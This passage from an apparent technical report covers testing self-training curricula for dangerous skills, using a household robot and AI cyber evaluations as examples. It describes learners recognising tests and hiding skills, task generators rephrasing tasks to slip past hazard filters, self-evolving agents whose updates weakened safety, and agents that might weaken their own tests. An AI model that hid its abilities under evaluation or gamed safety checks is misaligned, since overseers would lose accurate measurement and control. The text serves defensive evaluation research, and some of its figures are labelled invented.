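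where $S$ is the success rate on the probe. Suppose the main robot goes from 3% to 35% and the control from 3% to 13%, because any robot that moves more precisely gets better at latches. The curriculum's own contribution is 22 percentage points. That figure helps developers decide which tasks to repair. The decision to stop training should depend on the 35%, since the robot can open the locks whatever taught it to.

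### What zero successes can rule out

Most early checkpoints will show no successes at all. If the true success rate is $p$, the probability of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For 60 runs, $p_{\max}$ is 4.9%. A robot with that success rate would open a lock about once every two days if it tried ten times a day.

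The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but five runs on the same lock may not be. If the robot always gets the same result on a given lock, the test contains only 12 independent results, and the bound rises to 22%. Adding locks is usually more informative than repeating runs on the same ones. More runs do not help if real homes contain a type of latch that the probe leaves out.

The stopping threshold should account for this uncertainty. Suppose the developers decide in advance that the robot may open at most 10% of child locks, and pause training whenever the test can't rule out a higher rate at 95% confidence. With 60 independent runs, they can continue training after one success, which gives an upper bound of 7.7%. Two successes raise the bound to 10.1%, so they pause.

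| True success rate | Chance of a pause at one checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12% |
| 5% | 81% |
| 10% | 99% |

This rule catches nearly all robots at the limit, but it also produces false alarms. A robot with a true rate of 1% would trigger at least one pause over ten checkpoints 73% of the time. A sensible response to a first alarm is to do a few hundred extra runs on new locks, and to discard training only if those confirm the result.

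### Scoring partial progress

A pass-or-fail score can stay at zero while a learner gets closer to a dangerous skill. The UK's AI Security Institute avoids this in its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", divides an attack on a company into 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. A score that counted only full completions would have given Opus 4.6 a zero, the same as a model that failed at the first step.

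Simple arithmetic shows why progress is hard to detect on long tasks. Suppose each of the 32 steps succeeds with the same probability, independently of the others, and the first failure ends the attempt.

| Success per step | Average steps completed | Full completions | Chance that ten attempts include no full completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% | 71% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% | 12% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% | 0.1% |

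If developers counted only completed attempts, a learner at the first level would usually look harmless, even though a modest improvement at each step would make it dangerous. For the child lock, the steps could be touching the latch, pressing the catch, holding it down while pulling, and opening the door.

A low average may only show that the model got stuck early. Mythos Preview failed a second range, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but AISI warns that this doesn't show that the model can't attack such equipment, because it got stuck on ordinary computer systems earlier in the chain. Developers can test a later step directly by starting some runs just before it, for example with the catch already pressed.

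That negative result also became outdated. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved the industrial range in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 completions of "The Last Ones" could be chance, but the first success on the industrial range overturns the earlier finding. In February 2026, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models exceeded this trend. A probe result therefore needs an expiry date, which for a learner in the middle of a curriculum is the next checkpoint.

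Steps are also a poor measure of how a learner would fare against resistance. AISI's ranges grant network access from the start and have no active defenders or penalties for setting off alerts. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), another set of simulated networks, includes decoys and defensive pressure. Frontier models completed a substantial share of its attacks, but they triggered decoys and left warning signs, and their results varied across repeated runs. A robot that opens a lock after ten minutes of loud rattling is less worrying than one that opens it silently, so the probe should also record time and noise.

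### Tracing a failure to an update

When a probe result worsens between checkpoints, developers need to know what caused the change. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) object that Shao and colleagues showed that agents became less safe overall but did not establish that self-evolution caused particular failures. To fill this gap, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues built their benchmark around pairs of agents.

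The agents work as personal assistants in a simulated workspace with 89 files of emails, calendars, health records and other data. Their weights never change. One agent in each pair first completes five ordinary tasks and can revise its operating instructions, memory procedures or tools in response to feedback. The researchers then prevent further changes and give it five safety tests. The other agent takes the same tests without having made any updates. Agents receive feedback on whether they completed a task but never see their safety scores, so they can't adapt to them.

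The updates made the agents more useful, raising task completion on the safety tests from 35.7% to 47.2%. They also caused harm through small conveniences. In one case, an agent rewrote a tool so that it removed sensitive details only on request, when it should have removed them by default.

The updated agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%). The paired agents without updates failed none, partly because the researchers searched for tests that those agents would pass. Across all the candidate tests, the updated agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32.2%) and the agents without updates failed 833 (24.3%). In 514 of these tests only the updated agent failed, and in 242 only the agent without updates failed, so some updates made an agent safer. The difference of about eight percentage points across all candidates is a better guide to the average effect than the 44-point difference on the 720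 selected tests. Neither figure predicts how often updates cause failures in ordinary use, because the search was designed to expose such failures.

Das and colleagues also had a language model, Kimi K2.5, judge whether each failure could be traced to an earlier update. Kimi K2.5 was also one of the three models under test. Its judgments can suggest a likely cause, but the paired agents differ in all their updates at once. Das and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison attributes a failure to self-evolution as a whole, and that attributing it to one update would require an agent that differs only in that update.

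Developers can run that comparison for updates stored as files. If an agent has made five updates, they can remove each in turn and repeat the failed test, which means testing five extra versions of the agent. This doesn't identify the cause when either of two updates is enough to produce the failure, because the agent still fails when only one is removed, so developers should also try removing pairs.

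To undo a suspected task's effect on a robot's weights, the developers would have to return to the checkpoint before that task and train again without it. Frequent checkpoints greatly reduce the training they would have to repeat.

The benchmark also shows why a probe should record actions as well as reasoning. A monitor that read Kimi K2.5's written reasoning caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs in a test set and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only 54.8% of the harmful outputs when the agent had been revising its tools, because an agent can reason harmlessly and then call a tool with a dangerous flaw.

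### Searching for skills without names

The probes so far all test for skills that someone has named. To look for unnamed ones, developers can let a model invent the tests. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a method in which one model, the "scientist", maps the abilities of another, the "subject". The loop works much like OMNI-EPIC's, with an archive and a filter for novelty, but it tests the subject without training it. The scientist writes each family of tasks as code, tries it on the subject and adjusts the difficulty. The subject then attempts each new task several times, and the system records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

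With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, from legal interpretation to puzzles, at about ten cents per task. GPT-4o showed some odd gaps. For example, it solved a riddle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three simple arithmetic operations in a row.

Lu and colleagues checked the tasks with an online survey of people who had experience with language models. The participants judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Agreement between the automatic scoring and the participants reached an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines precision (the share of recorded successes that people also counted as successes) with recall (the share of successes according to people that the system recorded):

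$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

The automatic judge was slightly too generous on average, and it agreed less with the participants on very difficult tasks. The participants had at most two minutes per task, so their judgement of the hardest ones may also be unreliable.

A lenient judge is better than a strict one for finding dangers, since a false success only takes up some of a reviewer's time. However, the judge sometimes made the more serious mistake of marking a success as a failure, as it did when GPT-4o correctly solved the equation $2x^2+3x-5=0$ with the answers 1 and −2.5. If the system recorded a robot's first successful imitation of the resident's voice as a failure, nobody would look at it.

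To use this method with a curriculum, developers could run the scientist at each checkpoint and compare the results with those from the previous checkpoint. Reviewers would then read only the tasks that the learner has newly solved. If the robot could already do 700 of 1,300 tasks and can now do 740, they would read 40. This suits the problem better than reviewing every proposed training task, because the robot has shown it can do every task on the list. A person still has to decide which tasks are dangerous, since the scientist searches for interesting tasks rather than harmful ones.

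The map will always be incomplete. After 5,000 rounds, about a fifth of GPT-4o's proposals were still new. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced GPT-4o as scientist but GPT-4o remained the subject, it found 2,873 tasks, including abstract and interdisciplinary ones that GPT-4o had not proposed. Developers should therefore use several scientists and not rely on the curriculum's own generator alone, because it is likely to miss the same skills twice. Lu and colleagues tested the method only on single text replies, so applying it to a robot would require a simulator and much more computing time per task. They recommend the method as an addition to existing safety tests.

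### When the learner can do more than the test shows

A learner can have a skill and still fail a probe that doesn't bring it out. The robot may run out of time, misunderstand the instruction or lack a tool it would have in a real home. Researchers call the effort to draw out a system's full ability **elicitation**. AISI gave each attempt on its ranges up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit. A test with a tenth of that budget would have underestimated the model's ability.

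Developers can check a probe with a positive control, a learner they know has the skill. They could train a separate robot to open child locks, in isolation and on different locks, and give it the probe. If it opens only 60% of the locks, the probe misses part of the skill. As a rough correction, the 4.9% bound from 60 failed runs becomes $4.9\%/0.6\approx 8\%$. This assumes that the probe works equally well for both robots.

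Developers can learn more by letting a copy of the robot briefly practise the skill on a few locks outside the probe, then testing it. If the copy succeeds after 20 attempts, when an untrained robot needs 2,000, most of the skill was already present. They should delete the copy afterwards.

Some learners may recognise the test and behave differently, as happened in the 2026 cyber evaluations when models took real systems for simulations. If a learner with a true success rate of $p$ recognises a probe with probability $r$ and then hides its skill, the test measures $(1-r)p$ instead of $p$. A robot that can open 40% of child locks but recognises nine tests in ten would succeed in 4% of runs. It would have about a 9% chance of opening no locks in 60 independent runs and so passing the test.

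More runs of the same kind won't correct this. It helps to give the probes the same rooms, instructions and scoring display as ordinary tasks, and to mix the two together. Developers can check whether the probes blend in by training a simple classifier to separate them from training tasks using only what the robot observes. If the classifier is right 95% of the time, the robot could probably learn to tell them apart too. A classifier's failure is weaker evidence that the robot can't, since the robot may detect a difference that the classifier misses.

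The two kinds of probe also need different incentives. In a capability probe, developers can offer the usual reward for opening the lock, so a robot trained to seek reward has a reason to show its ability. A propensity probe has to leave the choice open, for example by putting a useful object behind a lock that the robot has been told to leave alone. Good behaviour in a propensity probe is weak evidence if the robot can tell that someone is scoring the run.

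### Keeping probes out of the archive

A probe that leaks into the archive is no longer a fair test, because the learner may practise on it. Later success could then reflect memorisation of 12 particular locks. Practising on the probe can also teach the learner the skill the developers wanted to detect.

A failed probe may do even more harm than a solved one. If an archive like OMNI-EPIC's included the record "open the child lock: failed", the generator might build easier tasks that lead up to opening the lock.

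Developers should therefore store probes and their results where neither the generator nor the learner can read them. An agent with a memory can also carry a probe into later training. To prevent this, the agent should not be able to update itself during a test, as in SEABench, and it is safest to run the test on a copy. An automatic check can also compare each new training task with the probes. If the generator produces a near-copy of a probe, that probe needs replacing even if nothing leaked.

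Automated discovery produces thousands of working tasks, which makes it tempting to train on tasks that are also needed for testing. Lu and colleagues suggest that models could use such tasks to improve themselves. A developer who wants to do this should first divide the tasks into training and test sets by skill, because a random split could put one child-lock task in each set.

### When a probe finds the skill

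A probe can detect a skill only after the learner has acquired it. In a sealed simulator, a robot that has learned to open virtual locks has not yet harmed anyone, and the developers can delete the policy. But a software agent with an open internet connection could use a new skill before the next checkpoint is probed, so probes can't replace limits on its access during training.

Shao and colleagues recommend recording every change a self-evolving agent makes, testing changed components before use, and keeping a reliable way to return to an earlier safe version. If a curriculum runs a probe after every 50 tasks, rolling the robot and the archive back to the last safe checkpoint discards up to 50 tasks of training.

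Trial training can shorten this delay. A copy of the robot trains on a proposed batch of tasks and is then tested in the probe environment. The main robot trains on the batch only if the copy passes. The copy may acquire the dangerous skill, but it isn't trained further. This method roughly doubles the amount of training, and the main robot may differ from the copy after training on the same batch, so it needs its own test at the next checkpoint.

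The developers can also use a partial score to decide when to pause training, before the robot has the complete skill. For example, they could stop when the robot presses the catch and pulls at the same time in half of its runs, even if it has never opened a lock. This rule would sometimes stop a robot that was only getting better at ordinary cupboards, and the developers can use the control robot to help judge how often that happens.

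## Testing and revising the definition while the curriculum runs

When a probe shows that the household robot can open child locks, the developers have to stop the robot from using or building on the skill. They also have to find out why their definition didn't keep the robot from learning it, correct the definition, and check that the new version still lets the robot learn useful skills.

### Responses and their side effects

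Each point of action allows different responses, and each response can cause a new problem.

| Point of action | Response | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's instructions | Instruct: forbid child-lock tasks in the prompt | The generator may ignore the rule |
| Proposed task | Reject the task | The generator may rephrase it, and later tasks may lose a stepping stone |
| Proposed task | Repair it, for example by changing the reward | The repaired task may still teach the skill |
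| Proposed task | Hold it for a person to review | The queue grows, and the robot misses useful practice |
| Trained learner | Roll back to an earlier checkpoint | The robot loses everything it has learned since |
| Archive | Remove the task | The skill stays in the robot's weights |

Rephrasing is most likely when developers train the generator and reward it only for accepted tasks, because any wording that gets a child-lock task past the filter then earns reward. Similarly, *Skill Self-Play* (2026) warns that a generator rewarded for hard tasks often writes badly defined or unsolvable ones. The paper's remedy is to give no reward for tasks that fail a validity check. If developers added a hazard filter to that check, training would push the generator toward tasks that pass the filter, regardless of what those tasks taught.

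A generator can drift towards rephrased tasks even if its weights never change. Suppose it writes ten child-lock tasks, and the filter accepts only the one that calls the lock a "stiff catch". That task enters the archive, and the generator uses it as an example when writing later ones.

Developers can look for signs that the task generator has adapted to the main hazard filter by running a second hazard check that has no effect on training. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) likewise logs its measures of curriculum quality for analysis but never uses them as rewards, as filters or to choose a checkpoint. If the main filter rejects fewer tasks each week while the second check flags more of the accepted ones, the generator has probably adapted to the filter.

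Rejecting a bad update also doesn't stop a bad version that is already running. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly edit small programs that decide whether an agent may carry out an action. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed replacements failed the safety tests. Keeping the current program left an unsafe program running in all 14 cases, while restoring the original program made the system safe in all of them. A curriculum therefore needs a default for when the current version and every proposed update fail, such as pausing or returning to a checkpoint that passes the current tests.

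Checks on updates can prevent a lot of useful learning. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards for self-improving agents cut harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2% but raised missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. The check's result matched later results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, measured similar drawbacks on a simulated robot arm. A check before release blocked all 12 planted faulty skill versions but also rejected 22.5% of the sound ones. A detector that watched for performance drops after release caught only 9 of the 12. Waiting for such a detector is especially risky in a curriculum because, as *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* points out, a learner can reinforce an unsafe habit over many rounds.

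### The selective discovery benchmark

To judge whether a definition works, developers need to measure what the robot learns under it. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a benchmark for this in 2020, called **selective discovery**. It uses MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm whose grid cells are called niches. The search receives lists of wanted and unwanted niches, and must find high-scoring solutions for all the wanted ones without ever finding a high-scoring solution for an unwanted one.

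The researchers would control which solutions the search uses as parents for new ones. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest choosing parents by how the niches are related in meaning. To find solutions for "open a jar" but not "open a child lock", the household robot's search might build on solutions for twisting a tap and avoid those for pressing a catch. They also propose a simpler version, in which the search finds as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall.

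Nobody appears to have published a run of the full benchmark. The closest experiment to the simpler version is in *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity* (2022), where a robot explored varied ways of moving inside a circular safe area. Over ten runs, it rarely took even one step outside and never went more than 50 cm beyond the edge, while robots that chose behaviours at random strayed far outside. The experiment measured how safely the robot practised. It did not test whether a search can avoid acquiring a capability, because a robot that can walk inside the circle can also walk out of it.

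Other researchers have steered skill discovery with human preferences. *Controlled Diversity with Preference* (2023) gives the example of a cooking robot that might discover how to hurt people with a kitchen knife, and limits the search to parts of the environment that people prefer. In *Do's and Don'ts* (2024), Kim, Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on four videos of wanted behaviour and four of unwanted behaviour, then multiplied the reward for diverse skills by the classifier's score. Their agents learned to run in many directions while avoiding rolls, flips and areas marked as hazardous.

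In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) replaced the videos with written descriptions such as "agent flips over". A model that compares images with text scored the robot's behaviour against these descriptions. In a simulated running task, an unguided method flipped in over 70% of episodes. The video method flipped in over 35%, and its classifier had partly learned to recognise the floor's colour instead of the robot's posture. Among the methods that learned to move widely, the new one flipped least and covered about as much ground as the others.

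These methods don't invent tasks, and their hazards are places and postures that people specified in advance. *OMNI* does choose tasks. It suggests that human or AI feedback could make its model of interestingness less likely to select dangerous ones, but leaves the question open.

### An acceptance test

Developers can use the selective discovery benchmark as an acceptance test for a definition if they also record which proposed tasks the filter accepts and rejects. They can then measure hazardous tasks accepted, harmless tasks rejected, wanted skills gained and unwanted skills found.

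Combining the measures into one number would hide important differences. Kim and colleagues score "safe state coverage" by adding a point for each safe state the agent reaches and subtracting one for each hazardous state. An agent that reaches 30 safe states and 10 hazardous ones therefore gets the same score as one that reaches 20 safe states and no hazardous ones. When Yang and colleagues deliberately added errors to their judge's scores, flips became more common but the area covered hardly changed, so a test that measured only coverage would have missed the faulty judge.

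A test that leaves out the wanted skills is just as misleading, because a definition that rejected every task would score perfectly on it. Qin and colleagues built a safety shield that screened each of a robot arm's actions. It cut violations by 98% to 100% on five of six tasks, but it did so by discarding whole actions, and the robot completed none of the tasks.

For the skills, let $W$ be the set of wanted skills, $U$ the set of unwanted ones and $s_t(k)$ the robot's success rate on the probe for skill $k$ at checkpoint $t$, with $T$ the last checkpoint. With limits of 80% and 10%, the two measures are

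$$\text{gained}=\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{k\in W}\mathbf 1\{s_T(k)\ge 0.8\},\qquad \text{found}=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{k\in U}\mathbf 1\{\max_t s_t(k)\ge 0.1\}.$$

A wanted skill counts only if the robot still has it at the end, while an unwanted skill counts if the robot had it at any checkpoint, because the benchmark requires the search never to find it. A robot that learned to open child locks in week two and forgot how in week five would fail.

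The original benchmark gives the search both lists, so it can't show how a definition handles dangers nobody listed. The acceptance test should therefore include some unwanted skills that only the testers know about. The following results are invented.

| Filter | Hazardous tasks accepted | Harmless tasks rejected | Wanted skills gained | Listed unwanted skills found | Hidden unwanted skills found |
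|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 of 100 | 0 of 1,000 | 36 of 40 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 5 |
| Alarming words in the content | 30 of 100 | 150 of 1,000 | 25 of 40 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 5 |
| Full definition | 8 of 100 | 60 of 1,000 | 33 of 40 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 5 |
| Reject everything | 0 of 100 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 2 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 |

The full definition is clearly the best of these, but it still fails the benchmark because the robot found a listed unwanted skill. It also did little to stop the robot from finding the hidden ones. Developers should set the pass marks before they see any results, for example at least 32 wanted skills, no listed unwanted skills and at most one hidden unwanted skill. They also need new hidden skills for each test, since they will adjust the definition once they know which ones the robot found.

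One run of the curriculum is not enough to test a definition. Qin and colleagues found that a single method's best success rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3% depending on the random seed. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running a search for a fixed period, then splitting it into copies with different seeds to see how far they diverge. Developers could make these copies from the checkpoint where they introduce a new definition. If none of ten copies finds an unwanted skill, the chance that another copy would find one could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

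### Versions, old labels and descendants

Every change to a definition should create a numbered version, and every label should record the version that produced it. Otherwise, a task that passed an old version will look as safe as one that passed the current version.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of keeping a system's old scores after the rules change. Some of their edited programs saved money by storing an agent's permission and checking it again only when a version number changed. The researchers then added a rule that let somebody else withdraw the permission without changing that number. Systems that kept the old scores ended up with an unsafe program in 22 of 48 runs, although the archive in each of those 22 runs contained a correct one. Systems that rescored the archive under the new rule ended up with a correct program in all 48 runs. But rescoring fixes only the problems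 that the new tests cover. On separately written tests, 3 of those 48 programs were still unsafe, compared with 25 when the systems kept the old scores.

A related experiment separated the program that was running from the program the language model edited next. Testing only the programs chosen for editing left unsafe programs running in 22 of 72 runs, while testing the running programs left none on the main tests. Similarly, relabelling a curriculum's archive protects later tasks but doesn't change a robot that has already trained on the old ones. The robot is also harder to fix, because developers can replace a program completely but can't remove a single skill from a robot's weights.

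Developers therefore need to find and relabel a newly flagged task's **text descendants**, which are tasks that the generator wrote with the flagged task among its examples. They also need to find its **policy descendants**, which are versions of the robot that trained on the flagged task or started from a policy that did, and run new probes on them.

Text descendants multiply quickly. OMNI-EPIC, for example, shows the generator about ten archived tasks each time, so a new task can have ten parents and a hundred grandparents. Deleting every descendant would soon empty the archive, so it makes more sense to relabel them and remove only those that meet the new criterion. If a single robot trains continuously, every checkpoint after the flagged task is a policy descendant.

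Little evidence supports this kind of repair. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes between containing unsafe behaviour, restoring an earlier state, proving a deletion and letting people contest decisions. It notes that several of the studies it reviews did not show that the descendants of an unsafe item had been deleted or repaired.

### One revision from start to finish

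Suppose the household robot has trained on 640 tasks, with a checkpoint saved after every 50, and the definition is on version 7. The generator produces a task in which the robot answers the phone in the resident's voice. A reviewer puts the task on hold, and the developers temporarily block every task that rewards the robot for imitating someone's voice. All the numbers in this example are invented.

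They then write version 8, which adds impersonation. The robot breaks the rule if a listener takes its voice for a particular person's, unless the listener knows a robot is speaking. A voice-recognition program measures how similar the robot's voice is to the person's, the limit is 10% of probe runs, and unclear cases go to a reviewer.

Next, they apply version 8 to the whole archive. The classifier flags 12 tasks, and reviewers confirm 5. The earliest of those 5 is task 431, "Order the shopping through the smart speaker". It had passed earlier versions because it looked like an errand. But the speaker accepts orders only in the resident's voice, so the robot earned its reward by imitating the resident. The generator had used task 431 as an example for 30 later tasks. Four of these are the other confirmed cases, and the other 26 stay in the archive.

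The developers run an impersonation probe on copies of the stored checkpoints, using voices that the robot has never heard in training.

| Checkpoint | Successful imitations in 60 runs |
|---|---|
| After task 400 | 0 |
| After task 450 | 4 |
| After task 500 | 15 |
| After task 640 | 33 |

The skill appeared between tasks 400 and 450, which is consistent with task 431 being the cause but doesn't prove it. The developers could try to train the skill out of the current robot, or go back to the checkpoint after task 400. Zhang and colleagues found that repairing the original program restored safety more often than repairing the failed one, though the advantage depended on the language model. The developers choose the older checkpoint. It last passed its probes under version 5, so they first run all the version 8 probes on it.

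It passes, and the robot trains again on 235 of the 240 later tasks. At an hour per task, as in OMNI-EPIC, this takes about ten days. The retrained robot succeeds in 1 of 60 imitation runs, so the upper bound on its success rate is 7.7%, below the limit.

Finally, the developers repeat the acceptance test with a new set of hidden skills. The robot now has 32 wanted skills, down from 33, because it can no longer tell family members apart on the phone. The developers add a task that rewards recognising voices but not copying them, then run the impersonation probe again in case the new task brings impersonation back.

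If ten days were too long, the developers could lock the robot's speech software to one factory voice and keep the current policy. That would block access to the skill, but anybody who unlocked the software could still use the skill.

### Who may change the definition

The generator and the learner should have no way to edit the definition. This takes some care when an agent can modify its own code. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent that develops itself. It treats prompts, tests, review rules and recovery procedures as things the agent might weaken while trying to improve. The system records changes in Git, which keeps earlier versions of files, and enforces some limits independently of the agent, including a spending cap and a separate channel for the human operator.

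*Ouroboros* also warns that switching to another model can change what a system refuses without any visible change to its interface. Switching models can likewise change what a hazard classifier flags. If developers replace the model that applies the definition, they should give the classifier a new version number and repeat the acceptance test, even if the definition's wording stays the same.

Small changes to settings matter too. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) describes a method that uses human preferences to steer robots away from hazards. Reversing the sign of one parameter can make the same method discover skills that people object to, so anyone allowed to edit such a parameter can effectively change the definition.

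People who want the curriculum to progress quickly have a reason to loosen the definition, so they shouldn't be able to do it alone. A sensible arrangement would let any reviewer block a type of task for a few days, but require approval from somebody outside the curriculum team to make the block permanent or to remove a category from the definition. Permanent blocks need approval because they can also prevent the system from learning useful skills.

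An outside auditor can't simply repeat the run to check it. Sheth and colleagues point out that small changes early in an open-ended process can lead to very different results, which makes it hard to reproduce an outcome or find its cause. The auditor therefore needs a record made at the time, containing:

- each version of the definition, with its classifier model, prompts and limits, who approved it and why;
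- every proposed task, including rejected ones, with its code, reward, parents and labels;
- the robot's checkpoints, and the tasks it trained on between them;
- all probe and acceptance results, including failed ones, with the pass marks and the date on which the developers set them.

With this record, the auditor could relabel a random sample of accepted tasks, follow one removed task through all its descendants, and run secret probes on a stored checkpoint. The developers should keep the record where the generator can't read it and limit who else has access, because the rejected tasks can be used to teach dangerous skills.

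### Speed, novelty and safety

All this checking takes time. Sheth and colleagues argue that some such trade-off is unavoidable, because an open-ended system can't maximise speed, novelty and safety at once. They define speed as the rate at which the system produces new things, novelty as how original those things are, and safety as how well the system keeps to its constraints and avoids harm.

Sheth and colleagues' main example is OpenClaw, the software agent that changed its own instructions. Within 60 days of launch, it reportedly had more than 300,000 users and its registry held over 5,400 skill files, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. These figures are consistent with growth outpacing safety work, but they don't show that speed or novelty caused the vulnerabilities, because the paper reports no experiment and has no slower or less varied registry for comparison.

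The claim that safety, variety and training speed can't all be at their maximum is plausible whenever checking takes time, since a generator that skipped the checks would be faster. The further claim that improving two always worsens the third is much stronger, and the results from Yang and colleagues count against it. Their robots trained for as many steps as the unguided ones and covered about as much ground, but flipped far less often, so a better method improved safety without an obvious loss of variety or training speed. But they trained in a fixed environment with a known hazard, so the results are only limited evidence about a generator that keeps inventing tasks.

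The trade-off is more convincing once developers have chosen a method and can adjust only its strictness. The safeguards in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* and the release check by Qin and colleagues both blocked useful updates along with harmful ones.

Developers could test the claim by running the same curriculum at several speeds and levels of novelty, applying the acceptance test at each setting, and then repeating the runs with a more accurate hazard check. If the robot then found fewer unwanted skills at every setting and gained as many wanted ones, the stronger claim would be false for that curriculum. If the number of hidden unwanted skills kept rising with novelty however accurate the check was, Sheth and colleagues would have a much better case. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

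Sheth and colleagues also recommend that developers state the balance they have chosen and suit it to the application, with more freedom for art and games than for robots. Setting pass marks for the acceptance test is a practical way to do this. One developer might require 38 of 40 wanted skills and tolerate two unwanted ones, while another might accept 30 and tolerate none. An auditor can see each developer's choice from the pass marks.
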